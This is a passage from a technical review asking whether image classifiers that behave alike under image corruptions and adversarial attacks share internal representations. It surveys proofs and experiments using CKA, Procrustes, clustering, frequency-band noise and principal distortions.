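The mean canonical correlation between the embeddings is then at least $1-d_{\text{logit}}^2/(M\mu_M)$, where $\mu_M$ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along any of their $M$ main directions. The bound is weak if the logits barely vary in one of those directions, since a small difference between the models' logits there can correspond to a large difference between their embeddings.

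If neither model ever gives a category a probability below some $\tau$, the KL divergence also bounds the logit distance, with $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With 1,000 categories, $\tau$ can't exceed 0.001, so this factor is at least 190,000 and the bound is of little use in practice.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the consequences by training student networks to imitate a teacher. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities, and others minimised the difference in logits. One dataset contained pictures of birds from 33 classes, each bird with a marked attribute such as the colour of its crest. The teacher had learned both the classes and the attributes, but the students saw only its class outputs.

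| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear decoder | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on logits | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

Both students name the birds about equally well, but a linear decoder recovers the attribute from only one of them and performs barely above the 3% chance level on the other. On CIFAR-100, where the students reached 48% and 49% accuracy, the correlations with the teacher were 0.52 for the KL student and about 0.77 for students trained on logits. Similar class accuracy therefore does not guarantee even the weakest kind of shared computation, which is having the same linearly readable information in the last hidden layer.

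These results suggest that saving all the logits for each corrupted image, instead of only the top label, would be an easy way to make corruption tests much stricter. The tests would still compare outputs, with a guarantee only for the last hidden layer and only when there are enough categories.

### Earlier layers

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the guarantee to earlier layers. Suppose that training always leads to the same outputs, and that the layers after the chosen one change small distances by at most a factor of $1+L$ in either direction. Two trained models then have the same activations at that layer, up to a rotation, reflection or shift and an error of at most

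$$\epsilon=c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the model. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, $L$ is zero and so is the error. In the earlier example, A's second layer preserves distances, but B's shrinks one of them tenfold. A guarantee that covers both needs an $L$ of 9, which makes the square root about 9.9 and the guarantee very loose.

Nelson and colleagues note that the condition is hard to test, although several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. Robust classifiers are probably a difficult case. To classify a foggy photograph correctly, a network has to bring the foggy and clear versions together at some stage. If a later layer does this, it shrinks the distance between them, and the outputs are then weak evidence of how far apart they were before that layer.

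### From similar representations to similar behaviour

The inference works better in reverse. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define both kinds of similarity in terms of information. Two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are functionally similar for a task $Y$ if neither has information about $Y$ that the other lacks:

$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)=0.$$

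Two representations are representationally similar if they have the same information about the whole input $X$, not only about the label $Y$. Because the image determines the correct label, two representations with the same information about the image also have the same information about the label. The converse fails, because two representations can both contain the label while only one contains, for example, the background colour.

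In practice, information matters only if a later stage can use it. Almudévar and Ortega therefore restrict the definition to information that a chosen family of functions, such as linear functions, can extract. The one-way implication still holds if combining any two functions in the family gives another function in the family.

One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, using stitching to measure functional similarity. When representational similarity was close to its maximum, the stitched network almost always kept at least 95% of the receiver's accuracy, but many pairs with low representational similarity also reached that level. The experiments with colour patches showed that stitching can succeed between networks that rely on different cues, which may account for some of these low-similarity pairs. The study included no vision transformers and did not stitch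 convolutional networks to fully connected ones.

Two layers are "functionally similar" here if they hold equal information about the task, even if their networks give different answers. For example, if we set all the weights in A's second layer to zero, its hidden layer stays the same but its output is always (0, 0). The hidden layers of the two versions are functionally similar, although the networks behave differently. So the result does not mean that networks with similar representations must have similar corruption profiles, because their final layers may use the same information differently. To apply the result to corruptions, one could train a new linear classifier on the same layer of each network, using foggy photographs. If the two classifiers differ clearly in accuracy, the layers differ in the linearly readable information they hold about foggy images.

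Almudévar and Ortega also prove that functional similarity on a detailed task implies functional similarity on any coarser version of it. On CIFAR-100, layers were nearly always at least as similar for the 20 broad categories as for the 100 narrow ones. So agreement on a corruption test with 16 broad classes, such as LAION-C, is easier to achieve than agreement on ImageNet-C's 1,000 classes, and is weaker evidence about what the representations have in common.

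### What the proofs leave open

Most of these proofs show that networks with the same behaviour can have different representations, but not that training produces such networks. Braun and colleagues set aside the question of how a network would arrive at a given solution, and the elephants appeared in their networks' representations only because they optimised for them. Before that optimisation, the same networks had representations that reflected the digit classes, as is usual for networks that start from small weights.

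Training may well favour a small part of the solution manifold. Braun and colleagues mention evidence that gradient descent prefers solutions with certain optimal properties, even when the training objective doesn't require them. If these properties include small weights and activations, trained networks could end up with similar geometry for the same reason that networks robust to weight noise do. Nielsen and colleagues also note that some researchers have found linearly related embeddings after ordinary training, although the KL divergence doesn't guarantee them.

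The value of a match as evidence depends on how often networks match without sharing a computation. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule used a rate of 80% for illustration. The proofs establish that such matches can occur, but they are equally compatible with a rate of 80% and a rate of one in a million.

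## Experiments that measure robustness and internal similarity in the same networks

Only experiments can show how often trained networks behave alike while computing differently, and they must measure both behaviour and activations in the same networks. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that few studies have done this. Even fewer have used corrupted images.

### A hundred ResNets and nineteen corruptions

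The closest test is by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They trained 100 ResNet-14s on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on clean images averaged 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. They wanted to know whether networks that differed more in accuracy under a corruption also had more different representations:

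1. Choose a corruption and measure every network's accuracy on it.
2. Take the most accurate network as the reference.
3. Choose a layer and measure the distance between the reference's activations and each other network's, using clean test images.
4. Correlate these distances with the gaps in accuracy.

They repeated this for 19 corruptions and 14 layers, using two of the measures described earlier, the Procrustes distance and linear CKA (subtracted from 1 to make it a distance). The table gives Spearman correlations averaged over the layers. These correlations use only the rank order of the values.

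| Corruption | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 0.171 | 0.161 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| JPEG compression | 0.149 | 0.102 |
| Brightness | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Speckle noise | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Fog | −0.029 | −0.039 |
| Frost | −0.062 | −0.081 |
| Contrast | −0.225 | −0.145 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.060 | 0.057 |

With 99 networks compared with the reference, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1. Only the Procrustes result for contrast is more than two standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce about one such value among 19. It also has the wrong sign, since networks with more distant activations were closer to the reference in accuracy. For networks that differ only by seed, similar accuracy under a corruption therefore gives almost no information about how similar their representations are.

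The two measures do track behaviour in some cases. In the same study, both correlated with how well linear decoders trained on different layers of ResNet-14s could classify other sets of images, at between 0.36 and 0.51. Ding and colleagues also tested 100 copies of the language model BERT, which differed only in the seed of their final training stage, on sentence pairs designed so that a shortcut based on shared words fails. Accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and its correlation with distance was 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, even though the distances were computed from activations on ordinary sentences.

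Ding and colleagues suggest that the corruption results may be weak because accuracy varied less in those tests. This seems likely, since the earlier figures for 50 ResNet-50s had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 2.4 points on the four corruptions listed, which leaves little variation for a similarity measure to correlate with. In ReSi, a benchmark of similarity measures, Klabunde and colleagues also found that the measures correlated only weakly with differences in clean accuracy among ResNet-18s that differed by seed.

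CKA may also miss differences that affect accuracy. Ding and colleagues tested this by deleting principal components (directions in which activations vary) from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of the components before the damaged layer was further from the original, as measured by CKA, than a layer from another training run. By then, the accuracy of a linear decoder on a two-way task had fallen from 80% to 63%. The Procrustes distance reached the same threshold after they had deleted about 85% of the components, when accuracy was 70%.

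The experiment on corrupted images compares accuracy on one corruption at a time, so it doesn't test whether networks with similar accuracy profiles across corruptions have similar representations. All 100 networks also share an architecture and training data, so the near-zero result doesn't rule out a stronger relationship among more varied networks.

### More varied models, and some untrained ones

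Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, found a much stronger relationship in a more varied set of 19 vision models. The set included convolutional networks and transformers, trained with or without labels, and some networks with random weights. The 20 test datasets ranged from silhouettes and stylised photographs to new tasks such as recognising flowers.

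For each dataset, Bo and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on each model's activations, mostly from the last hidden layer. They scored how similarly each pair of models behaved, using error consistency, patterns of confusion between categories, output probabilities and several other measures. They then correlated the average of these scores with the similarity of the models' representations.

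| Representational measure | Mean correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The measures that compare overall geometry agree best with behaviour. Regression and CCA more readily rate networks as similar. Bo and colleagues observe that regression can predict an untrained network's activations quite well from a trained network's, although the two networks behave very differently.

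The untrained networks probably account for much of the correlation. Bo and colleagues used d′, the gap between group averages in units of their spread, to quantify how well each measure separates groups of models. Even the weakest behavioural measure separated trained from untrained networks with a d′ of 1.68, while the best reached only 0.61 between architectural families. The Procrustes measure also separated trained from untrained networks, with a d′ of 3.73.

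Bo and colleagues mention untrained versions of four architectures. If the 19 models include one of each, then 60 of the 171 pairs consist of a trained and an untrained network. Suppose these pairs score three standard deviations lower than the others on both behavioural and representational similarity, and that the two kinds of similarity are otherwise unrelated. The two would still correlate at 0.67 over all pairs. The reported correlation may therefore be weak evidence about pairs of competent classifiers such as VGG-19 and ResNet-18.

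Using new linear classifiers also makes a high correlation more likely. They take the compared activations as input, so models whose activations have nearly the same geometry will tend to give similar answers. A model's own final layer might use the activations differently. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* raises the same concern, that a layer may contain information later layers don't use, so it evaluates similarity measures by the effect of disabling groups of units.

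Bo and colleagues don't expect a good measure to reproduce the behavioural scores exactly. Their correlations are averages over 20 datasets, so they don't show how well any measure tracks behaviour under noise, blur or compression in particular.

### Predicting robustness from clusters of clean images

A different approach is to predict a network's robustness from how its own activations are arranged. Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* with ten convolutional networks and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. They expected a network to be more robust if its last hidden layer grouped clean images of the same category together.

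To find such groups without using the labels, they ran two clustering methods. K-means divides the images into a fixed number of clusters by their distance to the nearest cluster centre. Multicut starts from the distances between pairs of images and decides which pairs to separate, so it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. One way to score the result is by its purity,

$$\text{purity}=\frac1N\sum_k\max_\ell|S_k\cap \ell|,$$

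the share of the $N$ images that belong to the most common category $\ell$ in their cluster $S_k$. If one cluster holds four dogs and a cat, and another holds three cats and two dogs, the purity is (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7.

Ho and colleagues divided each network's clustering scores by its clean accuracy, then compared the results with the share of clean accuracy the network kept under corruption, averaged over 19 corruption types and five severities. Across the 12 networks, K-means purity explained 83% of the variance in robustness. The product of the purities from both methods explained 87%. A simpler indicator, based on how much within-category distances overlapped with between-category distances, explained only 27%.

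Clean accuracy has to be ruled out as an explanation, because both measures are divided by it and more accurate networks also tend to be more robust. In the published figures, clean accuracy alone explains 71% of the variance in robustness. After removing its effect, K-means clustering accuracy, a stricter relative of purity, still correlates with robustness at about 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.9 across 12 networks. The corresponding correlation for the combined indicator is 0.82, but that indicator was the best of seven that Ho and colleagues compared on the same 12 networks.

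These results suggest that a network's robustness may be related to the structure of its representations of clean images. But networks can be similarly robust without having similarly structured representations, as was the case for four of these networks.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | K-means purity (%) | Share of clean accuracy kept under corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | 73.5 | 44.0 | 52.1 |
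| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 58.6 | 52.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.2 | 71.2 | 64.5 |
| DeiT-S | 81.2 | 70.8 | 71.3 |

BN-Inception and ResNet-50 are equally robust on average, but their purities differ by almost 15 points. Inception-ResNet-v2 and DeiT-S have nearly the same purity but differ in robustness by about seven points.

Two networks with equal purity could still have different geometries, because purity measures how well a network groups each category, not where it places the groups. For example, the two small ResNet-18s described earlier, one with trucks next to ships and the other with trucks next to horses, could have the same purity. The indicator also predicts only average robustness, and two networks with the same average can have very different corruption profiles.

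### Similar changes to the weights

*Robust Weight Signatures* (2023) compares how training for different corruptions changes a network's weights. A robust weight signature is the difference between the weights of a network trained to withstand a corruption and those of a standard network. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, signatures for the same corruption always had a cosine similarity above 0.5. The average similarity between signatures for different corruptions was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. Unrelated vectors with this many entries would have a cosine similarity very close to zero.

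Training against the same corruption changes the weights in partly the same way, even with different images and categories. But this finding applies to networks whose weights correspond one to one, so it can't be applied directly to ResNet-18 and VGG-19, which have different layers. It also starts from networks known to have been trained similarly, rather than from networks with matching test results.

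### The study that is missing

No published study appears to have correlated the corruption profiles of many models with the similarity of their representations. That would be the most direct test of whether matching profiles are evidence of similar representations.

It could use 50 trained models, compute the correlation $r_{ij}$ between the adjusted profiles of every pair, and measure the similarity $s_{ij}$ of their representations. A simple analysis would fit

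$$s_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1 r_{ij}+\beta_2|A_i-A_j|+\beta_3F_{ij}+\beta_4T_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $A_i$ is the clean accuracy of model $i$, $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the models belong to the same architectural family and 0 otherwise, and $T_{ij}$ does the same for shared training data and augmentation. The coefficient $\beta_1$ then shows whether a matching profile predicts similar representations beyond these other causes.

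Leaving out such causes could change the conclusion completely. Suppose profile similarity and representational similarity correlate at 0.5, but each also correlates at 0.7 with the similarity of the training data. After controlling for training data, the correlation between them is

$$\frac{0.5-0.7\times0.7}{1-0.7^2}\approx0.02.$$

The study should also use corruptions that overlap little, as measured by the score from *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*.

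The 50 models would form 1,225 pairs, but each model appears in 49 of them, so the pairs are not independent and an ordinary significance test would greatly overstate the evidence for a relationship. One remedy is to shuffle the models' names in one of the two similarity tables many times and count how often the resulting relationship is at least as strong as the real one. Several training runs of each architecture would again provide a baseline.

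Researchers would also have to choose the layers, the measures and the images. Two networks might have similar activations on clean photographs but respond differently to fog, so the study should compare activations on both clean and corrupted images. It should leave out untrained networks or analyse them separately.

### Image inversion and the claim of convergence

Researchers have studied internal similarity much more in adversarially trained networks than in networks robust to corruptions. Their results may not apply to corruptions such as fog or blur, because these, unlike adversarial attacks, aren't designed to fool a particular network.

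Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) argue in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that the usual comparisons overestimate how similar networks are, because many features occur together in photographs. Dog ears usually come with dog fur, so a network that responds to ears and one that responds to fur will have similar activations on ordinary pictures of dogs.

Their remedy is image inversion, which creates an image containing mainly the features that a chosen network uses. It starts from a target image $x$ and a seed image $s$ from another category. An optimiser then adjusts the pixels of the seed to minimise

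$$\frac{\|f^L(s)-f^L(x)\|_2}{\|f^L(x)\|_2},$$

where $f^L$ gives the activations in the last hidden layer. The adjusted seed has nearly the same representation as the target in the chosen network. If that network recognises dogs only by their fur, the optimiser has no reason to add ears. A second network that relies on ears will then respond differently to the inverted image and the target, although the two images look the same to the first network. The reconstructions in STIR, the measure of shared invariances, work in much the same way but start from random pixels.

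With this method, Jones and colleagues found that networks of different architectures were much less similar than ordinary comparisons suggested. But similarity rose with adversarial robustness, and they concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, regardless of architecture. They also found an asymmetric overlap between the representations of robust and non-robust networks.

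Part of the rise may follow from robustness itself. As Klabunde and colleagues show with examples, inverted images from a standard network look almost exactly like the seed, because tiny changes are enough to move the network's activations to the target. A second network may not be affected by those changes and may still recognise the seed. In a robust network, tiny changes have less effect, so the optimiser has to add visible parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish. Most other networks would respond to these too. Inversion therefore shows that standard networks are sensitive to details that don't affect others, but it may exaggerate how similarly robust networks respond to everything else.

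### The re-test on three datasets

In 2025, Klabunde and colleagues tested the convergence claim more broadly, using networks trained on ImageNet, on its 100-category subset ImageNet-100, or on CIFAR-10. Training strength is the largest change an attack could make to an image during adversarial training, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. It was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 3 on the two ImageNet datasets, and at most 1 on the smaller CIFAR-10 images. They compared networks only with others trained on the same dataset at the same strength.

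Klabunde and colleagues measured the similarity of last hidden layers using CKA, Procrustes, the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours, and representation topology divergence, which compares how the image representations connect into clusters and loops at different distances. On ImageNet, representations became more alike by all four measures as training got stronger, so the original finding was not an artefact of CKA.

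On ordinary images from the other two datasets, ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10, however, only neighbour overlap correlated significantly with training strength. Similarity was high at every training strength on ImageNet-100 but not on CIFAR-10. On inverted images, similarity increased with training strength for all three datasets. The claim of convergence therefore depends on both the training data and the images used for the comparison.

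As training strength increased, pairs of networks gave the same label to ordinary images less often, and the differences between their output probabilities became more variable. On inverted images, agreement increased, in line with the similarity scores.

Lower accuracy could explain some of the disagreement, because adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean images, and networks that make more errors can disagree on more images. Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement was well below the maximum that the networks' accuracies allowed, but that maximum assumes that their errors overlap as much as possible.

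Klabunde and colleagues then looked for the source of the disagreement in the most robust ImageNet networks, trained at strength 3. They checked whether the representations differed only for the images on which two networks disagreed. By three of the four measures, the representations of those images were more similar than those of the other images. By the fourth, neighbour overlap, they were slightly less similar, by less than one neighbour out of ten. Klabunde and colleagues have no explanation for the higher similarity.

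That left the final classification layer, which they replaced with a new linear classifier trained for 30 passes through the ordinary ImageNet training set. They left the rest of the network unchanged. The new classifiers were less accurate on clean images than the original ones and lost some adversarial robustness. Lower accuracy would normally reduce agreement, but the new classifiers agreed with each other more than the original ones did, and more than standard networks did. The main exceptions were pairs that included a ResNet-18, whose new classifier did poorly.

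The retraining shows that networks with similar last hidden layers can give much more similar answers than they originally did. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original answers differed because the hidden layers become similar only late in training, leaving the classifiers too little time to converge. The new classifiers' shared training recipe may also have made their answers more similar, particularly because it used ordinary images instead of attacked ones. In either case, the original networks had similar representations but behaved differently. Replacing the final layer reduced robustness without changing the representation before it, so robustness also depended on that layer.

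### Training against different kinds of attack

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used CKA to compare the internal representations of networks made robust by training against quite different attacks. Some attacks changed pixel values within a set limit, and others optimised patterns that resembled snow, JPEG damage or stripes. The networks were versions of ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and on two ten-category subsets of ImageNet.

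Networks trained against different pixel attacks had similar representations at every attack strength tested. Networks trained against visually unrelated attacks were also surprisingly similar, but only at lower strengths. This second result is hard to interpret because training against a very weak attack is close to ordinary training, so the networks may be similar because neither attack has changed them much.

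Cianfarani and colleagues found that robust and standard networks had very different representations, even when they shared an architecture and dataset. They also found that distant layers within a robust network were much more alike than those within a standard one. A high CKA between layers of two robust networks is therefore weak evidence that those layers perform the same function, since a layer in one network may resemble many layers in the other.

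An optimiser adapts each snow or JPEG attack to the network under attack, unlike the corresponding corruption, which may look similar. Finding similar representations in networks trained against these attacks therefore doesn't show that networks with similar accuracy on snowy or compressed photographs also have similar representations.

### Decision variable correlation

Most measures of representation include features that are irrelevant to the task. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compare only the part of a representation that best separates two categories. For cats and dogs, the method works as follows:

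1. Record both networks' activations for the same pictures of cats and dogs, and reduce each network's activations to 25 principal components.
2. In each network, find the direction that best separates cats from dogs.
3. Project every picture onto this direction. Its position is the decision variable, which shows how strongly the activations favour "cat" or "dog".
4. Correlate the two networks' decision variables across the cats, and then across the dogs.
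5. Repeat for all pairs of categories and average the results.

Because the correlations are computed within a category, two networks that can both tell cats from dogs score highly only if they also rate the same cat pictures as more cat-like. Error consistency can't measure this agreement when both networks label every cat correctly, but decision variables can, because they can still vary from one picture to the next.

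Noise in the decision variables would lower the correlation even between identical representations. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split each network's units in half and obtain a decision variable from each half. They then divide the typical correlation between halves of different networks by the typical correlation between halves of the same network. If these correlations are 0.48 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.6.

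They applied this to pictures of objects from eight categories on natural backgrounds. Nine adversarially trained networks correlated with one another at 0.69 on average (standard deviation 0.09), and much less with networks trained without attacks. Among 43 networks trained in the ordinary way, those from the same architectural family were more similar than those from different families.

Qian and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks converge to a common solution despite their different architectures. This agrees with the ImageNet results on representations, but they also note that the nine networks were trained with similar adversarial procedures, which could have made them alike in ways that other methods of producing the same robustness would not. Earlier results on shared invariances support this caution. A network trained with standard adversarial training and one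 trained with MART had similar robustness but shared fewer invariances than two networks trained with the same method.

The method also assumes a new, optimal linear classifier, as in the study by Bo and colleagues. Klabunde and colleagues' retrained classifiers show that the networks' own final layers may classify images quite differently.

### Which direction each result supports

Some studies test whether networks with similar robustness also have similar representations, while others test the separate question of whether a certain kind of training makes representations alike. The studies also differ in whether they examine image corruptions or adversarial attacks.

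| Study | Behaviour or robustness | Relationship tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Corruptions | Gap in accuracy and distance between representations | Almost none between training runs |
| Ho and colleagues | Corruptions, and attacks | From one network's clusters to its average robustness | Strong for corruptions in 12 networks, weaker for attacks |
| *Robust Weight Signatures* | Corruptions | From training on the same corruption to similar weight changes | Partly similar |
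| Bo and colleagues | Altered images and new tasks | Similar behaviour and similar representations | Strong for geometric measures, with untrained networks included |
| Jones and colleagues | Attacks | From robust training to similar representations | Supported with inverted images |
| Klabunde and colleagues | Attacks | From robust training to similar representations and answers | Representations converge on ImageNet, but answers don't |
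| Cianfarani and colleagues | Attacks | From training against different attacks to similar representations | Similar for related attacks |
| Qian and colleagues | Attacks | From robust training to similar decision variables | Strong in nine networks |

Other studies give somewhat better support for inferring similar behaviour from similar representations. The one-way pattern that Almudévar and Ortega found by stitching layers together held whether they allowed only rotations and reflections between the layers, those plus changes of scale, or any affine transformation. But the re-test of the convergence claim shows that networks with similar last hidden layers can make different predictions.

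The studies of attacks also compare networks by how robust they are, rather than by how closely their robustness matches. In the experiments of Cianfarani and colleagues, for example, a standard network had 0% accuracy under attack. Two such networks match perfectly in robustness, yet on ImageNet their representations are less alike than those of two robust networks. Similar representations there are associated with both networks being robust, not with their being equally robust.

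The same could be true of corruptions. Two networks that both classify foggy photographs well may have more in common than two that both fail on them, since there are many ways to fail. A correlation between corruption profiles can't distinguish these cases, because it ignores the overall level of error. Studies would therefore have to test whether high robustness predicts similar representations, and test separately whether closely matched profiles do.

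## Tests designed to expose internal differences

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the corruptions in ImageNet-C for coverage. They expected gains on the benchmark to indicate general robustness because the corruptions were "varied and great in number". Many of them, such as fog and JPEG compression, also occur in real photographs. These are good reasons for a robustness benchmark, but Hendrycks and Dietterich did not select the fifteen corruptions to distinguish between accounts of how a network works. A test can do that only if the accounts predict different results.

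For example, a network might recognise dogs by the texture of their fur or by the thin outlines of their ears. Blur removes both cues and noise hides both, so accuracy should fall in either case, and the drop would not show which cue the network uses. A picture with a dog's outline and an elephant's skin would distinguish the two, because a network that uses texture should answer "elephant" and one that uses outlines should answer "dog".

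To improve on a standard set of corruptions, researchers can use a corruption whose effect on accuracy has a known link to something inside the network, or search for image changes that particular networks respond to differently.

### Noise in one band of frequencies

Noise confined to one band of spatial frequencies disturbs only fine detail, only coarse shading, or something in between. If noise in a band lowers a network's accuracy a lot, the network presumably relies on that band. This inference requires a model of how accuracy depends on the frequencies the network uses.

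The simplest model is linear. Imagine a classifier that decides between two categories by a weighted sum of an image's frequency components. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$, spread evenly over band $b$, adds to this sum a variance proportional to

$$\sigma^2\,\overline{w_b^2},$$

where $\overline{w_b^2}$ is the average squared weight in the band. Accuracy falls to a given level once the added variance reaches a given amount. If the average squared weight is four times as high in one band as in another, noise with half the standard deviation does the same damage there. The noise thresholds therefore reveal how heavily the classifier weights each band, but not the signs of the weights or the patterns they form.

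Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied this method to 14 people and 76 networks:

1. Convert photographs from 16 broad categories to grey and reduce their contrast to 20%, so that strong noise stays within the range of possible pixel values.
2. Add Gaussian noise of four strengths in each of seven bands. Each band is one octave wide, which means that its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The band centres run from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image.
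3. For each band, find the noise strength at which accuracy drops to 50%.
4. Fit a bell curve to the sensitivities across the seven bands.

The fitted curve is called a channel. Its peak is the frequency at which noise does the most damage, and its width at half height is the bandwidth. People had a channel one octave wide. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98 octaves, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so the networks failed under noise at many frequencies that hardly affected people.

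The channel's bandwidth, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51% of the variance in shape bias across all the networks, and networks with narrower channels relied more on shape. Among adversarially trained networks, the same three properties explained 66% of the variance in accuracy under attack.

This corruption test supports a limited conclusion about what happens inside a network. If two networks have clearly different channels, and the linear model is roughly right, the networks use different ranges of frequencies. A difference in accuracy on foggy photographs doesn't support such a specific conclusion.

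### What a frequency estimate leaves open

Real networks are not linear, so noise in one frequency band can disrupt the processing of another. The noise could push activations outside the range that batch normalisation is calibrated for, regardless of which frequencies the network uses. One could check for this by removing a band from the image instead of adding noise to that band, but Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods give different results in people.

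The estimate also depends on details of the procedure. Subramanian and colleagues used a few dozen images per noise condition, which gives a standard error of eight or nine percentage points near the 50% threshold. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, repeated the test with the whole ImageNet validation set and all 1,000 categories, on 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but differed in training.

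Gavrikov and Keuper also changed how they scored accuracy, dividing each network's accuracy under noise by its accuracy on the same low-contrast images without noise. They did this because adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast images even without noise. If a network starts at 55%, weak noise in almost any band can push it below a fixed threshold of 50%, which makes its channel look wide. A network that starts at 90% has to lose more than 40 points to fall below the same threshold.

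Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training widened the channel, but in Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements, the networks with the narrowest channels had been adversarially trained. The fixed threshold may explain the earlier result, although the two studies also used different images, categories and networks. Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between the channel's centre and any of their tests of accuracy or robustness. They also doubt that peak sensitivity is a useful measure, because most values clustered around 1.

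Even a correct estimate shows only which frequencies a network is sensitive to. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using networks trained to make their activations more like recordings from the human visual cortex. These brain-guided networks were more adversarially robust than ordinary ones and relied more on frequencies between 28 and 56 cycles per image, the band people rely on most. Across the brain-guided networks and their controls, reliance on this band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness.

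Shao and colleagues then trained other networks to rely on chosen bands. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions scrambled outside the chosen band. The networks' reliance shifted as intended, but those trained to rely on the 28–56 band became less robust than ordinary ones. Training networks to rely on low frequencies improved robustness only modestly.

Of all the steered networks, those steered towards both bands had the frequency profile most similar to that of the brain-guided networks, but their representational geometry was no closer to the brain's than an ordinary network's was. Two groups of networks can therefore have similar frequency profiles but different geometries. This limits what we can conclude from the frequency account of why corruptions overlap, because two networks that both favour coarse information may extract different things from it.

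### Principal distortions

A frequency test uses the same noise for every network. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues instead search for the image changes that best separate a given set of networks (*Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, 2024). They start with one photograph and measure how much small changes to it alter each network's representation.

If we add random noise to a layer's activations, slightly different images produce overlapping clouds of activations. A change to the image is easy to detect when the clouds hardly overlap. The Fisher information matrix measures this for all small changes at once:

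$$I(x)=\mathbb E_{r\sim p(r\mid x)}\big[\nabla_x\log p(r\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(r\mid x)^{\mathsf T}\big],$$

where $x$ is the image and $r$ the noisy activations. If the noise is Gaussian, independent and equally strong in every unit, the matrix is proportional to $J^{\mathsf T}J$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each activation changes when each pixel changes slightly. The sensitivity to a small image change $\epsilon$ is then

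$$d(\epsilon)=\sqrt{\epsilon^{\mathsf T}I(x)\,\epsilon}\;\propto\;\|J\epsilon\|,$$

which is simply how far the activations move.

Comparing these sensitivities directly would be misleading, because doubling all of a network's activations doubles every sensitivity. Feather and colleagues therefore compare ratios. They look for two image changes, the principal distortions, that make the networks disagree as much as possible about which of the two is larger:

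$$\{\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2\}=\arg\max_{u,v}\;\operatorname{Var}_n\left[\log\frac{d_n(u)}{d_n(v)}\right],$$

where the variance is taken over the networks $n$. An optimiser starts with two candidate distortions and adjusts their pixels step by step, keeping their size fixed.

The small linear networks from the discussion of proofs show what this method can and can't detect. Networks A and B give identical outputs, but B's first hidden unit responds ten times as strongly as A's. Changing the first input moves A's hidden layer by 1 and B's by 10, while changing the second moves both by 1. The log ratios are 0 for A and about 2.3 for B, so the method separates two hidden layers that no corruption test could tell apart. It can't separate A from D, whose two units carry the sum and the difference of the inputs. D is more sensitive than A by the same factor in every direction, so their ratios are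 always equal.

Arbitrary image changes reveal much less about how models differ. Feather and colleagues compared four simple models of early human vision and found that two random distortions gave all four nearly the same log ratio, while the principal distortions gave widely different ones. Gaussian noise is also a random distortion.

They then compared several layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 on 100 photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to the distortion concentrated in textured, high-contrast areas, and ResNet-50 to the one in smooth areas such as plain backgrounds. The same split appeared across three training runs of each network, so it was not specific to one seed. Adding one of the distortions to a photograph also tended to change one network's label but not the other's. The method also separated two more recent networks, an EfficientNet and a vision transformer. The transformer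 was more sensitive to the distortion with a visible grid, which matched the patches into which it divides an image.

When Feather and colleagues added versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on stylised images to the set, the principal distortions still separated the networks by architecture. When they added adversarially trained versions instead, the distortions separated the networks by training. They conclude that adversarial training changes local geometry dramatically and that training on stylised images does not. The second conclusion is too strong, because the method finds only the largest disagreement and could miss a considerable effect of stylised training that was smaller than the effect of architecture.

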